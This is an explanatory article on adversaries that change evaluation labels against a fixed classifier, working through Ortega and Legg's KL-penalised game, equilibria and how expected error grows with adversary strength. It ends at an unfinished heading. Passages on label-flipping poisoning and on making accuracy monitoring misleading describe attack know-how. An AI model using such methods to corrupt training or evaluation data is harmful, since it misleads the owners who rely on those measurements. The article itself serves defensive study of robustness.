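# Label-changing adversaries against a fixed classifier: the game, the growth of error, and defence by randomising

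## What does it mean to attack a classifier by changing the labels?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. In a spam filter, the standard example, each input is a list of numbers describing an email, such as how many links it has, how old the sender's domain is and which words occur. The label is the class that goes with the email, "spam" or "legitimate", and the filter uses the numbers to predict it. If a filter computes a spam score from 0 to 10 and marks everything from 5 upwards as spam, then 5 is its decision boundary, the point where the prediction switches from one class to the other. With two numbers per email instead of a single score, the boundary of a linear classifier is a straight line across a plane.

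Developers train a classifier on labelled examples and later check its predictions against new labels. An adversary can attack the classifier by changing these new labels, rather than the training data or the inputs, which are the usual subjects of research on attacks. *Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) treats this attack as a game. The "environment", the paper's name for whatever supplies the labels, reacts to the classifier's strategy and chooses labels that make the classifier err more often.

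The adversary in such a model need not be a person. Ortega and Legg mention an agent trained in a simulator that its designers know is inaccurate. The designers can assume that the real world differs from the simulator in a hostile way and work out countermeasures in advance. An adversary who changes labels can serve the same purpose for someone who expects the labels to drift but doesn't know how.

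### Three places to attack

Suppose a spam email scores 6, so a filter with its boundary at 5 catches it. An attacker can turn this correct answer into an error in three ways.

The sender can rewrite the email until it scores 4. It is still spam and the boundary is still at 5, but the filter now lets it through. Researchers call this evasion. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a paper on robustness testing, gives the usual formal definition. Given an input x with true label y and a trained model with parameters θ, the attacker looks for a small perturbation δ such that the model misclassifies x + δ. The paper allows several measures of "small". The attacker varies only δ, while y and θ stay fixed.

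An attacker can also change the training labels before the filter exists. If the attacker relabels the training emails that score between 5 and 7 as legitimate, training will tend to move the boundary to near 7, and the email with a score of 6 gets through. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) calls this label flipping, in which attackers alter selected training labels but leave the data unchanged.

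The last possibility is that this email's label changes after training. The email still scores 6, the boundary is still at 5, and the filter still marks it as spam, but the label used to evaluate the filter is now "legitimate". This adds one error, although no prediction has changed.

This last case is distinct only if the classifier is fixed in a fairly strict sense, meaning that its whole rule from input to prediction (or to the probabilities of each prediction) stays the same. Frozen weights are not enough. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) studies models that nobody retrains for a new task. The user supplies labelled example rows along with the row to classify, and the model predicts from the examples. One of the paper's attacks flips up to 20% of the example labels, and the paper measures how much accuracy falls. The attacker cannot change the weights, but the prediction depends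 on the example labels, so flipping them can move the effective boundary. For present purposes, the attack therefore belongs with poisoned training labels.

Whether an attack moves inputs or changes labels can also depend partly on how we describe it. Suppose spammers used to send emails that scored 8 and now send emails that score 4. The spammers' inputs have moved, but if we look only at emails that score 4, the labels have changed, because those emails were nearly always legitimate and are now often spam. Describing the attack as a change of labels alone is exact when the mix of inputs stays the same and only their classes differ. If there are also more emails that score 4 than before, the inputs have moved too.

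The nearest thing to an official vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For its 2025 edition Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, sorted attacks on predictive systems partly by what the attacker is able to do. They list six capabilities:

- control of the training data
- control of the model
- control of the test data, by which they mean adding perturbations to inputs
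- control of the source code
- query access, meaning that the attacker can submit inputs and see the predictions
- "label limit", which concerns whether the attacker controls the labels of training samples.

Their glossary also limits label flipping to training labels, so the taxonomy does not cover an adversary who changes the labels of test cases after the classifier is trained.

This follows from how Vassilev and colleagues set up the field. In their account, a deployed model meets new, unlabelled data, so there are no labels to change. They also define an integrity violation as forcing a system to misperform and produce predictions that suit the attacker, whereas a label-changing adversary leaves every prediction unchanged. They say the taxonomy is a starting point and not exhaustive, so I don't take the gap to mean that they consider the case unimportant. NIST (2026) has since published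 a draft successor, open for comment until December 18, 2026, which concentrates on agentic systems, meaning AI systems that take actions as well as make predictions.

The gap matters for monitoring. Vassilev and colleagues note that owners can usually detect poisoning that degrades a whole model if they monitor standard measures such as accuracy and precision. Those measures compare predictions with labels, so someone who controls the labels can make a healthy filter look poisoned or a poisoned one look healthy.

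### A changed world or a wrong record

The classification error is the share of inputs on which the prediction and the label differ. For example, a filter that classifies 95 of 100 messages correctly has an error of 5%. If the predictions or the labels are random, the expected classification error is the average of that share over the randomness.

Now let an adversary flip the labels of 10 messages that the filter handled correctly. The 5 old errors remain, 10 new ones join them, and the total is 15. If the adversary flips all 100 labels, the 95 correct answers become errors and the 5 errors become correct answers, which gives 95 errors. In general, flipping the labels of *a* correctly handled messages and *b* wrongly handled ones gives

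errors = 5 + *a* − *b*.

So flipping everything is not quite the worst case. An adversary who flips only the 95 correct ones gets all 100 wrong.

Knowing the filter helps the adversary little when the filter is accurate, because nearly all its predictions match the usual labels, but the adversary needs that knowledge against a poor filter. If the filter gets 95 of 100 labels right, flipping ten at random turns, on average, 9.5 correct answers into errors and 0.5 errors into correct answers. This raises the expected errors from 5 to 14, and ten well-chosen flips would raise them only to 15. If the filter gets just 60 right, ten random flips raise the expected errors from 40 to 42, while ten well-chosen flips raise them to 50.

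The arithmetic is the same whatever a "changed label" stands for, and it can stand for two quite different things.

One possibility is that the true class has changed. For example, criminals might take over a shop's account and send fraudulent offers that look just like its old newsletters. The filter works from the same numbers as before and makes the same prediction, but the messages that used to be welcome are now harmful. If this happens to 10 messages that the filter would have passed correctly, it really does mishandle 15 out of 100, and 10 more people have fraud in their inboxes.

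The other possibility is that the record is wrong. The 10 messages have not changed and the filter still classifies them correctly, but somebody has entered the opposite class in the log. This can happen wherever the labels come from outside. Vassilev and colleagues describe malware detectors trained on files that attackers can submit to threat-intelligence platforms, with labels supplied by antivirus signatures or other external methods. An owner who scores a finished detector against such labels is relying on a process that other people run. With 10 wrong records the measured error is again 15%, but the filter still misclassifies only 5 messages and no user is worse off yet. The harm comes when the owner acts on the figure, for instance by withdrawing a good filter.

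Retraining on the new labels is the obvious remedy if the true classes have changed, but it does harm if the records are wrong. In that case only the measurement of the filter was bad, and retraining makes the filter bad too, so the adversary has ended up poisoning the training data. An owner who sees only the error rate cannot tell whether the classes or the records have changed.

Ortega and Legg's mathematics covers both readings, because their classifier earns one point for each input on which it agrees with the environment's labels, whether or not those labels are true. The word "environment" suggests changed classes more than forged records. The results about error hold on either reading, but anyone making claims about harm needs to specify which one they mean.

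The terms "label shift" and "label flipping" can cause confusion here. In statistics, "label shift" usually means that the proportions of the classes change while the inputs within each class look the same. For example, spam might rise from 20% to 60% of all mail while a typical spam message is no different from last year's. An adversary who relabels particular inputs changes the chance of each label given the input, which statisticians more often call concept shift or concept drift. Ortega and Legg write of "shifting" one class towards the decision boundary, but their inputs stay where they are and only the labels change. "Label flipping" in the security literature normally refers to training labels, so it helps to specify each time which labels are flipped.

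### Chance, opponents and distance

So far the filter has been deterministic: the same email always gets the same answer. A randomised classifier is a probability distribution over classifiers, from which the owner draws one to make the prediction. If the owner uses filter A with probability 0.7 and filter B with probability 0.3, and only A would mark a certain email as spam, then that email gets the prediction "spam" with probability 0.7. Write *p* for this probability and *q* for the probability that the label is "spam". As long as the draw and the label are independent, the expected error on the email is

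*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

Independence here means that the adversary may know the odds but not the outcome of the draw. If the classifier answers "spam" with probability *p* = 0.7 and the label is certain to be "spam", the expected error is 0.3. With *p* = 0.5, the expected error is 0.5 whatever the label, so an adversary gains nothing by changing the label, but half the answers are wrong on average even before any labels are changed.

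Game theory can describe this kind of contest. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, the adversary might pay the filter's owner a dollar when the prediction matches the label and collect a dollar when it doesn't. A best response is a player's optimal strategy given what the other player does. If the owner predicts "spam" with probability 0.7, the adversary's best response is always to choose the label "legitimate", which wins 70% of the time. A saddle point is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In this game, the saddle point is for both players to choose each class with probability one half, so each wins half the time.

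Few environments are that free. Emails of a given sort have a usual class, and it takes some effort, or some unlikely events, to make them come out otherwise. Ortega and Legg therefore start from the environment's usual distribution over labellings (a labelling assigns a class to every input in the data set) and charge for departures from it. Their measure of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a new distribution P and a usual distribution Q it is

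KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*z*) ln [P(*z*) / Q(*z*)],

where the sum runs over the possible labellings *z*, and the unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. With a single email that is spam 90% of the time, leaving the odds alone costs 0. Bringing them down to 50% costs about 0.51 nats, and reversing them, so that the email is spam only 10% of the time, costs about 1.76. If the email had always been spam, any departure at all would cost an infinite amount, so an adversary under such a charge can never use a labelling that had no chance to begin with.

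Log-odds are a convenient scale for such changes. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which is 0 for a probability of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. Multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to the log-odds, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, while raising them from 3 to 4 raises it only from 95% to 98%. An adversary who shifts every label's log-odds by the same amount therefore most changes the probabilities that were near 50%.

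## How is the contest between classifier and environment written as a game?

In the game of Ortega and Legg, the classifier's owner picks a classifier *c*, the environment picks a labelling *z*, and neither sees the other's pick first. The score U(*c*, *z*) is the number of inputs on which the two agree. Each player starts with a prior strategy Q, its usual distribution over picks, and can move to a posterior strategy P but incurs a penalty for doing so. A deterministic classifier is a strategy that puts all its probability on one *c*.

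The score and the two prices go into a single objective:

J = E[U] − (1/α) KL(P(*c*)‖Q(*c*)) − (1/β) KL(P(*z*)‖Q(*z*)).

E[U] is the expected number of correct answers when the owner draws *c* from P(*c*) and the environment independently draws *z* from P(*z*). The second term penalises the owner for departing from its prior strategy, and the third does the same for the environment. The parameters α and β are called inverse temperatures, a term from statistical physics. Each penalty is divided by its parameter, so a value near zero makes the penalty for departing from the prior strategy large.

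The owner always tries to make J large. What the environment does depends on the sign of β. If β is positive, the environment also maximises J and so helps the classifier. If β is negative, the environment minimises J. With λ = −β for the adversary's strength, a hostile environment minimises

E[U] + (1/λ) KL(P(*z*)‖Q(*z*)).

The penalty still works against the environment, because the environment minimises this sum and any departure from its usual labels adds to it. The owner cannot gain from the penalty, because it doesn't depend on *c*.

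The size of β determines how far the environment moves the labels from normal. When β is near zero, the penalty for even a small departure outweighs the gain, so the labels stay close to normal. When |β| is large, the penalty hardly matters, and the environment can move almost all its probability to whichever labelling suits it best, provided that labelling had some probability to begin with. The formula is undefined at β = 0, but in the limit the environment does not react at all.

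Likewise, α = 0 means that the classifier does not react, so P(*c*) = Q(*c*). To model a trained classifier that nobody updates, one enters it as the prior Q(*c*) and sets α to 0, which leaves only the environment with a decision to make. Ortega and Legg do this when they attack a trained linear classifier.

The values of α and β are hard to interpret without the units of U. If the score were the fraction of 25 inputs classified correctly rather than the number, β would have to be 25 times as large to produce the same behaviour.

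### The environment's best response

Take the classifier's strategy as given, and let

U(*z*) = Σ P(*c*) U(*c*, *z*), summed over *c*,

be the expected number of correct answers if the labels come out as *z*. The environment has to choose probabilities P(*z*) that sum to 1 and optimise

Σ P(*z*) U(*z*) − (1/β) Σ P(*z*) ln[P(*z*)/Q(*z*)].

At the optimum, moving a sliver of probability from one labelling to another must make no difference. The derivative with respect to P(*z*) is therefore the same for every *z*:

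U(*z*) − (1/β)(ln[P(*z*)/Q(*z*)] + 1) = constant.

Multiplying by β and taking exponentials gives the best response,

P(*z*) = Q(*z*) e^(βU(*z*)) / N, where N = Σ Q(*z*) e^(βU(*z*)).

The constant N only makes the probabilities sum to 1. Because the KL divergence is convex, this point is a maximum when β is positive and a minimum when β is negative, so the same formula covers both friendly and adversarial environments.

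For an adversary, each additional correct answer under a labelling divides that labelling's weight by e^λ. Suppose two labellings are equally likely at first, and a fixed classifier gets 20 inputs right under one and 19 under the other. With λ = 1, the second becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the first. If the classifier got only 10 right under the second, that labelling would become about 22,000 times as likely as the first. The same λ can therefore have a much larger effect on a large data set than on a single input.

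### One email and two classes

Ortega and Legg illustrate the formula with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine that secretly places a reward behind one of its two arms in each round. The player gets 1 for pulling the arm with the reward and 0 for pulling the other. This is the same problem as classifying a single email into class 1 or class 2, with the machine as the environment.

The environment's prior is (0.4, 0.6), so the label is usually class 2. If the classifier always guesses 1, then U is 1 when the label is 1 and 0 when it is 2. The chance of a correct answer is the probability of label 1:

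P(1) = 0.4e^β / (0.4e^β + 0.6).

The paper uses four environments, with β at 1, 0, −1 and −2, and keeps α at 0 throughout. The formula gives these chances of being right:

| Environment | β | Always guess 1 | Always guess 2 | Guess by a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

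The coin column stays at 0.50 because a fair coin is right half the time whatever the label is, so the environment gains nothing by changing it.

The adversary with β = −1 leaves the constant guesser with some correct answers because always choosing label 2 carries too large a penalty. That choice would lower the expected score to 0 but add a penalty of 0.51 nats, for a total of 0.51. Doing nothing is better for the adversary, since it leaves the score at 0.40 with no penalty. The best response lowers the score to 0.20 with a penalty of 0.09 nats, for a total of about 0.29.

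The penalty also makes some labels easier to change than others. Lowering the probability of a label from 50% to 40% incurs a penalty of 0.02 nats, while lowering it from 99% to 89% incurs 0.17, more than eight times as much. A second bandit experiment in Ortega and Legg shows the effect with numerical payoffs. It has four arms with bell-shaped payoff distributions whose means run from −0.2 to 0.2 and whose standard deviations run from 2 down to 1, so the arm with the highest mean is also the least variable. Moving a bell curve with standard deviation σ by a distance *d* incurs a penalty of *d*²/(2σ²) nats, so the payoffs of the more variable arms are easier to shift.

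Ortega, Kim and Lee (2015) had already built such a model in *Reactive bandits with attitude*, where one continuous "attitude" parameter, β, sets how cooperative or adversarial the environment is. They set α to 30, which makes the player react strongly, and varied β from −3 to 3. Near β = 0, the player mostly pulled the arm with the highest mean. Adversarial environments lowered the payoffs of the arms it preferred, so it mixed between arms. In friendly environments it chose a single arm, and as β grew it switched to more variable arms, which the environment could improve more easily. The 2018 game adapts this model from bell-shaped payoffs to finite sets of moves.

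### What the environment knows

The environment must know the probabilities P(*c*) to work out U(*z*), but it doesn't need to know the outcome of the draw. Ortega and Legg describe this knowledge as privileged information about a private strategy, which the environment gets from past experience or "spying".

The coin-flipper's 50% accuracy depends on the environment fixing the label before it sees the guess. If the environment could see each guess first, it would treat a guess of 1 as it treats a classifier that always guesses 1, and likewise for 2. The coin-flipper would then be right 28% of the time at β = −1 and 13% at β = −2, which are the averages of the two deterministic columns.

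The paper's comparison of two players also shows that using each arm equally often is not enough. One player flips a fair coin for 1,000 rounds, while the other pulls arm 1 for 500 rounds and arm 2 for the next 500. Both use each arm about half the time. But the environment treats the second player's choice in each half as certain, so that player's expected average is the 28% or 13% given above. The coin-flipper gets 50% because the environment can't predict its next guess.

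For a spam filter, the timing of the draw therefore matters. An owner who draws one filter in January and uses it all year benefits from randomising only until an adversary works out which filter was drawn. That may not take long if the adversary can submit test emails and see how they are classified.

Ortega and Legg also offer a reading of the KL charges as limits on information. Let D stand for everything that the players might learn before choosing, and treat the posterior strategies as what they do after learning D. Averaged over D, the objective becomes

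E[J] = E[U] − (1/α) I(*c*; D) − (1/β) I(*z*; D).

Here I is mutual information, the average number of nats by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about the player's pick. The parameter β controls how much the environment's labels can depend on what it has learned about the classifier.

For example, suppose an owner always guesses 1 on half of all days and always guesses 2 on the others, and D indicates to the environment which kind of day it is. If the two labels are equally likely beforehand and β = −1, the classifier is right 27% of the time, and the environment's labels carry 0.11 nats of information about D. If the environment reacted without limit, every answer would be wrong and the labels would carry ln 2, or 0.69 nats. On this reading, a weak adversary may be just as hostile as a strong one but know less about the classifier.

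The KL term equals the mutual information only if the prior equals the average of the environment's reactions, as it does in this example, where 27% and 73% average to 50%. With the bandit's prior of 0.4 for class 1, the two reactions average to 0.42, so the KL term is slightly larger than the mutual information. Treating the KL term as mutual information still helps to explain what β might mean in practice.

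### When both sides react

If α is above 0, the owner can respond too. The same derivation gives

P(*c*) = Q(*c*) e^(αU(*c*)) / N′,

where U(*c*) is the expected number of correct answers for classifier *c* against the environment's strategy, and N′ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each player's formula now contains the other's posterior strategy. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is the best response to the other.

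An equilibrium always exists. The map from each pair of strategies to the pair of best responses is continuous, and it sends a closed, bounded and convex set of strategy pairs into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map leaves at least one pair unchanged, and that pair is an equilibrium. The argument works whatever the sign of β.

For an adversarial environment, more is true. With α positive and β negative, J is concave in the owner's probabilities and convex in the environment's, so the minimax theorem applies:

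max over P(*c*) of min over P(*z*) of J = min over P(*z*) of max over P(*c*) of J.

The equilibrium is a saddle point, so it doesn't matter which player announces its strategy first. It would matter if a player had to announce the action drawn from that strategy, as the coin-flipper's case shows. The KL terms make J strictly convex in one player's strategy and strictly concave in the other's, so there is only one saddle point.

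A friendly environment gives no such guarantee. With one email, even priors and α = β = 10, the players are in equilibrium if both choose class 1 with near certainty, or if both choose class 2 with near certainty. They are also in equilibrium if each chooses evenly between the classes, in which case they agree only half the time even though they want the same thing.

Ortega and Legg also describe equilibrium by a condition on net payoffs. For the environment, the net payoff of a labelling is

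J_Z(*z*) = βU(*z*) − ln[P(*z*)/Q(*z*)],

and the owner has the corresponding expression with α and *c*. In equilibrium, every labelling that the environment uses has the same net payoff, and so does every classifier that the owner uses. This follows from the best response. Taking its logarithm shows that J_Z(*z*) equals ln N, which does not depend on *z*. The intuition is that if one move had a higher net payoff than another, the player could gain by shifting some probability towards it.

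In one of the paper's simulations, the classifier's prior is to guess class 1 with probability 0.9, while the environment's prior is to choose label 1 with probability 0.1, so they agree only 18% of the time. With α = 10 and β = −10, the equilibrium probabilities of class 1 are about 0.42 for the classifier and 0.37 for the environment. The net payoffs are 4.50 for each of the classifier's guesses and −5.48 for each of the environment's labels. Agreement rises to 52%, even against an adversary, because the classifier can now move away from its poor starting strategy.

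### Computing the equilibrium

When α = 0 there is nothing to search for, since one application of the environment's formula gives the answer. When both sides react, Ortega and Legg use an iterative method. It keeps a log-weight L for every classifier and every labelling, starting from ln Q, and repeats four steps:

1. L(*c*) ← (1 − η) L(*c*) + η [ln Q(*c*) + α Σ P(*z*) U(*c*, *z*)]
2. P(*c*) ← e^(L(*c*)), divided by the sum of these values over all classifiers
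3. L(*z*) ← (1 − η) L(*z*) + η [ln Q(*z*) + β Σ P(*c*) U(*c*, *z*)], with the new P(*c*)
4. P(*z*) ← e^(L(*z*)), divided by the sum of these values over all labellings

The expression in square brackets is the log-weight of the best response, and the learning rate η sets how far each step moves towards it. Three of the paper's four simulations use η = 0.01, so each step covers 1% of the way, and the fourth uses 0.1. The learning rate can also shrink over time, slowly enough that the sum of its values still grows without limit.

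The smoothing matters because players who jump straight to their best responses can cycle forever. In the example with α = 10 and β = −10, a full jump (η = 1) makes the classifier choose class 2 with probability 99.7%. The environment then chooses label 1 almost always. The classifier switches to class 1, the environment switches to label 2, and the cycle repeats without approaching the mixed equilibrium.

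A more obvious method is to climb J in the owner's probabilities and descend it in the environment's, following the gradient in small steps. Ortega and Legg found this numerically brittle, especially for α and β near zero. The formula for J suggests this is because the gradient contains the factors 1/α and 1/β, so β = −0.01 multiplies the effect of any slight departure from the prior by 100. The four-step method multiplies by α and β instead of dividing by them, and at zero it leaves the prior in place.

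Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, later studied an update with the same algebraic form. They proved that it approaches the unique equilibrium exponentially fast when the steps are small enough, and noted that plain gradient steps diverge or cycle if the game has no penalty terms. Their theorem assumes that both players update at the same time and share a temperature, while Ortega and Legg's 2018 algorithm updates the environment second and allows α and |β| to differ. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that the 2018 algorithm converges, but does not prove it.

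### Where the idea comes from

The equilibrium is closely related to the quantal response equilibrium in economics. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) describes players who choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes. In equilibrium, every player chooses in this noisy way and expects the others to do so too. In the common "logit" form, the probability of a move is proportional to e raised to a multiple of its expected payoff. As the error goes to zero, the result approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

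Ortega and Legg relate this to their own game for positive inverse temperatures. A hostile environment also fits if it has payoff −U and a positive λ, since e^(λ(−U)) = e^(βU) when β = −λ. The remaining difference is that the logit form's prior treats all moves as equally likely. This is a minor obstacle, because Sokota and colleagues extend their results to penalties that pull towards an uneven prior.

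The economic version gives the same formula another meaning. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) explains that these probabilities also arise when Gumbel noise, a kind of random noise, disturbs the payoffs that players see. An adversary that misjudges its payoffs can therefore behave exactly like one that is penalised for using information. One could not distinguish the two from label frequencies alone, although *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) uses such frequencies to infer players' payoffs and how precisely they respond to them.

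The adversarial reading of the KL charge itself goes back to Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. They start with a single decision-maker who has no opponent and pays a KL penalty for departing from a prior. In the notation used here, with α positive, this person maximises E[U] − (1/α) KL(P(*c*)‖Q(*c*)). Ortega and Lee prove that the problem is equivalent to

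max over P(*c*) of min over C of { Σ P(*c*) [U(*c*) − C(*c*)] + Σ Q(*c*) e^(αC(*c*)) }.

An imaginary adversary subtracts an amount C(*c*) from the payoff of each option and incurs an exponential penalty for doing so. Its best strategy is to subtract most from the options whose probability the decision-maker has raised most above the prior.

Suppose an owner has two filters, A and B, with even prior odds and α = 1. If A gets about 2.2 more emails right on average, the owner's best strategy is to use A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. The imaginary adversary subtracts 0.59 from A's payoff and adds 1.61 to B's, which makes the two payoffs equal. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37, which is the KL penalty in nats. If the owner had always used A, the loss would have been 0.69. Spreading the probability protects against the adversary, but it means sometimes using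 the worse filter.

This imaginary adversary is distinct from the environment in the 2018 game. The environment changes the labels and incurs a penalty that β sets, while the imaginary adversary is another way of writing the owner's own penalty. When α is small, the adversary can impose losses on the owner with little penalty to itself, and the threat of these losses keeps the owner near the prior.

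Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, a paper with Legg and Ortega among its authors, extended the result to sequences of decisions and to other penalties. They also worked out which payoff changes the decision-maker is protected against. If Δ(*c*) is the amount taken off option *c*, the condition for a KL penalty is

Σ Q(*c*) e^(αΔ(*c*)) ≤ 1.

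For any change within this limit, the expected payoff is at least as high as the penalised objective. The two-filter example lies exactly on the limit, since 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. The adversary could not have lowered filter A's payoff by 0.59 without raising filter B's.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and are often unreliable. Its adversary shifts probability towards low scores by the same exponential formula, but its β is the penalty for a departure and so corresponds to 1/λ here.

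*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that an entropy penalty can exactly reproduce the worst case over a set of changed rewards, but not over changes in how one situation leads to the next. Changing labels alters only the reward for a prediction, so it counts as a change in rewards. However, an attack on the labels may exceed the limit that the owner's α implies, and then the guarantee does not bound the damage.

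## How does expected error grow as the adversary gets stronger?

A fixed classifier cannot answer the adversary, so α stays at 0 and the environment's best response alone determines the damage at each strength λ. It is easier here to count errors than correct answers. Let *n* be the number of inputs and W(*z*) = *n* − U(*z*) the number of errors that the classifier makes under labelling *z*. Replacing −λU by λW changes every weight by the same factor, which cancels, so

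P(*z*) = Q(*z*) e^(λW(*z*)) / N, where N = Σ Q(*z*) e^(λW(*z*)).

Apart from the results of named experiments, the error rates below are calculations from the model, not measurements of real filters.

### The slope is a variance

Differentiating the best response with respect to λ gives

dP(*z*)/dλ = P(*z*) (W(*z*) − E[W]).

A labelling gains probability if it produces more errors than the current average and loses probability if it produces fewer. Multiplying both sides by W(*z*) and summing over all labellings gives the growth of the expected number of errors:

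dE[W]/dλ = E[W²] − (E[W])² = Var(W).

In the original notation, the slope of the expected number of correct answers with respect to β is Var(U), which equals Var(W) because U and W add up to *n*. A variance can't be negative, so the expected error never falls as λ rises. It stays level only if the classifier performs equally well under every labelling with nonzero probability, as it would if it guessed each label by flipping a fair coin.

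The expected classification error is E[W]/*n*, so its slope is Var(W)/*n*. Two filters with the same accuracy, such as 5 errors per 100 emails on average, can therefore fare very differently if Var(W) differs between them.

- Suppose exactly 5 labels are always unusual, though not always the same 5. The variance is zero, and the error stays at 5% whatever λ is.
- Suppose each label is unusual 5% of the time, independently of the others. The variance is 100 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75, so the error starts to rise at a rate of 4.75 percentage points per unit of λ.
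- Suppose all the labels are usual 95% of the time and all of them are reversed 5% of the time. The variance is 475, and the error rises a hundred times as fast at first. It reaches 12.5% at λ = 0.01 and 99.9% at λ = 0.1.

An owner who knows only that the filter is 95% accurate can't tell which of these applies, so they can't say how well the filter would do against even a weak adversary.

As the adversary's strength λ goes to infinity, all the probability moves to the labellings with the most errors among those in the prior's support, meaning those with Q(*z*) above zero. If several labellings tie, they keep their prior proportions. The expected error therefore approaches the worst case within the support, which is 5% if exactly 5 labels are always unusual and 100% in the other two examples. Making a labelling's prior probability smaller, but still positive, doesn't change this limit, only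 how large λ must be to come close to it.

### When each label changes on its own

Now suppose that the classifier is deterministic and that the labels are independent under the prior. The prior is then a product with one factor per input. So is e^(λW), because W is the sum of the errors at the separate inputs. The adversary can therefore treat each input by itself. If the classifier errs at some input with probability ε before the attack, the probability afterwards is

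ε′ = εe^λ / (1 − ε + εe^λ).

The odds of an error, ε′/(1 − ε′), are e^λ times what they were. Taking logarithms,

ln[ε′/(1 − ε′)] = ln[ε/(1 − ε)] + λ.

At every input, then, the log-odds of an error rise by exactly λ. The table applies this to three starting points.

| λ | Starting from 1% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 12.5% | 54% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 28% | 76% |
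| 2.94 | 16% | 50% | 89% |
| 6 | 80% | 95.5% | 99% |

An error that starts at 5% grows at an increasing rate until it reaches 50%, at λ = ln 19 ≈ 2.94, and then at a decreasing rate. This agrees with the variance identity, since the slope at a single input is ε′(1 − ε′), which is largest when ε′ = 1/2.

The middle column assumes that every input starts with a 5% chance of error. If 5% is only the average, the column gives an upper bound, because ε′ is a concave function of ε and so, for a given average, the adversary can raise the error most when every input has the same chance of error. For example, if 90 emails out of 100 are certain to be classified correctly and the other 10 each have a 50% chance of error, the average error is 5%. It rises only to 7.3% at λ = 1, and it can never exceed 10%, however large λ is.

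The outer columns show why labels can seem to move towards the decision boundary before they flip. At λ = 1, 30% doubt about an input's label rises by 24 points to 54%, while 1% doubt rises by less than 2 points. Doubt is usually greatest where the two classes meet, which is also where a good classifier puts its boundary, so a weak adversary's changes are concentrated there. At λ = 6, the same two inputs reach 99% and 80%, so even inputs far from the boundary have mostly changed class.

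Ortega and Legg describe this sequence in an experiment with 25 inputs. The labels shifted towards the boundary at λ = 0.1, and almost all of them flipped at λ = 1. Their environment chose whole labellings generated by linear rules, so many labels changed together. Independent labels could not have flipped so soon, because λ = 1 would raise a 5% error only to 12.5%.

### Four points on a line

A smaller example shows what difference this makes. Put four points on a line, and let the classifier label them − − + +. The environment may only use threshold rules, which cut the line in one place and give one class to everything on the left and the other class to everything on the right. (The cut may also lie beyond the last point, so that all four points get the same class.) That leaves 8 of the 16 possible labellings:

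| Errors | Labellings | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | − − + + | 0.60 |
| 1 | − + + +, − − − + | 0.30 |
| 2 | + + + +, − − − − | 0.06 |
| 3 | + + + −, + − − − | 0.03 |
| 4 | + + − − | 0.01 |

The prior probabilities are invented for the example. They give 0.55 errors on average, or an expected error of 13.8%. To apply an adversary of strength λ, multiply each prior probability by e^λ once for every error and divide by the total:

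| λ | 0 errors | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors | 4 errors | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 13.8% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 31.3% | 6.9% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 33.7% | 11.1% | 9.2% | 5.0% | 25.9% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 27.1% | 14.7% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 4.6% | 6.8% | 25.2% | 62.1% | 85.6% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 12.8% | 85.6% | 95.9% |

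At λ = 0.1, the labellings with one error, in which the environment has moved the cut by a single point, gain the most probability. Their probability rises until the average number of errors passes 1, at λ ≈ 0.47, and then falls because they now have fewer errors than average. By λ = 2, the complete reversal is by far the most likely labelling, although it began with a probability of 1%.

The variance identity predicts the rise in error between λ = 0 and λ = 0.1 quite well. The number of errors has a prior variance of 0.6675, so the error rate should rise by about 0.6675/4 × 0.1, or 1.7 percentage points, as it does in the table. By λ = 1 the variance has roughly tripled, because labellings with no errors and labellings with four errors are then about equally likely.

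Threshold rules produce a larger error than independent labels with the same doubt at each point. If the labellings in each row of the first table share that row's probability equally, the label differs from the prediction 20.5% of the time at each inner point and 7% at each outer point. Independent labels with these probabilities would give an error of 29% at λ = 1 and 51% at λ = 2, against 47.3% and 85.6% with threshold rules. The variance of a sum includes the covariances between its parts, and under threshold rules an error at one point makes errors at other points more likely. The number of covariances grows with the number of inputs, so this effect can be much larger with 25 inputs than with 4.

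The rarest labelling, the complete reversal, has a prior probability of only 1% but a large effect on the error when the adversary is strong. If the reversal were impossible and its probability went to the labelling with no errors, the prior error would be 12.8% instead of 13.8%, a difference that few tests would detect. But the error could then never exceed 75%, and at λ = 3 it would be 71.5% instead of 95.9%. An owner who checks the classifier against 50 labellings drawn from the prior has about a 60% chance of never seeing the reversal.

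### Other ways to limit the adversary

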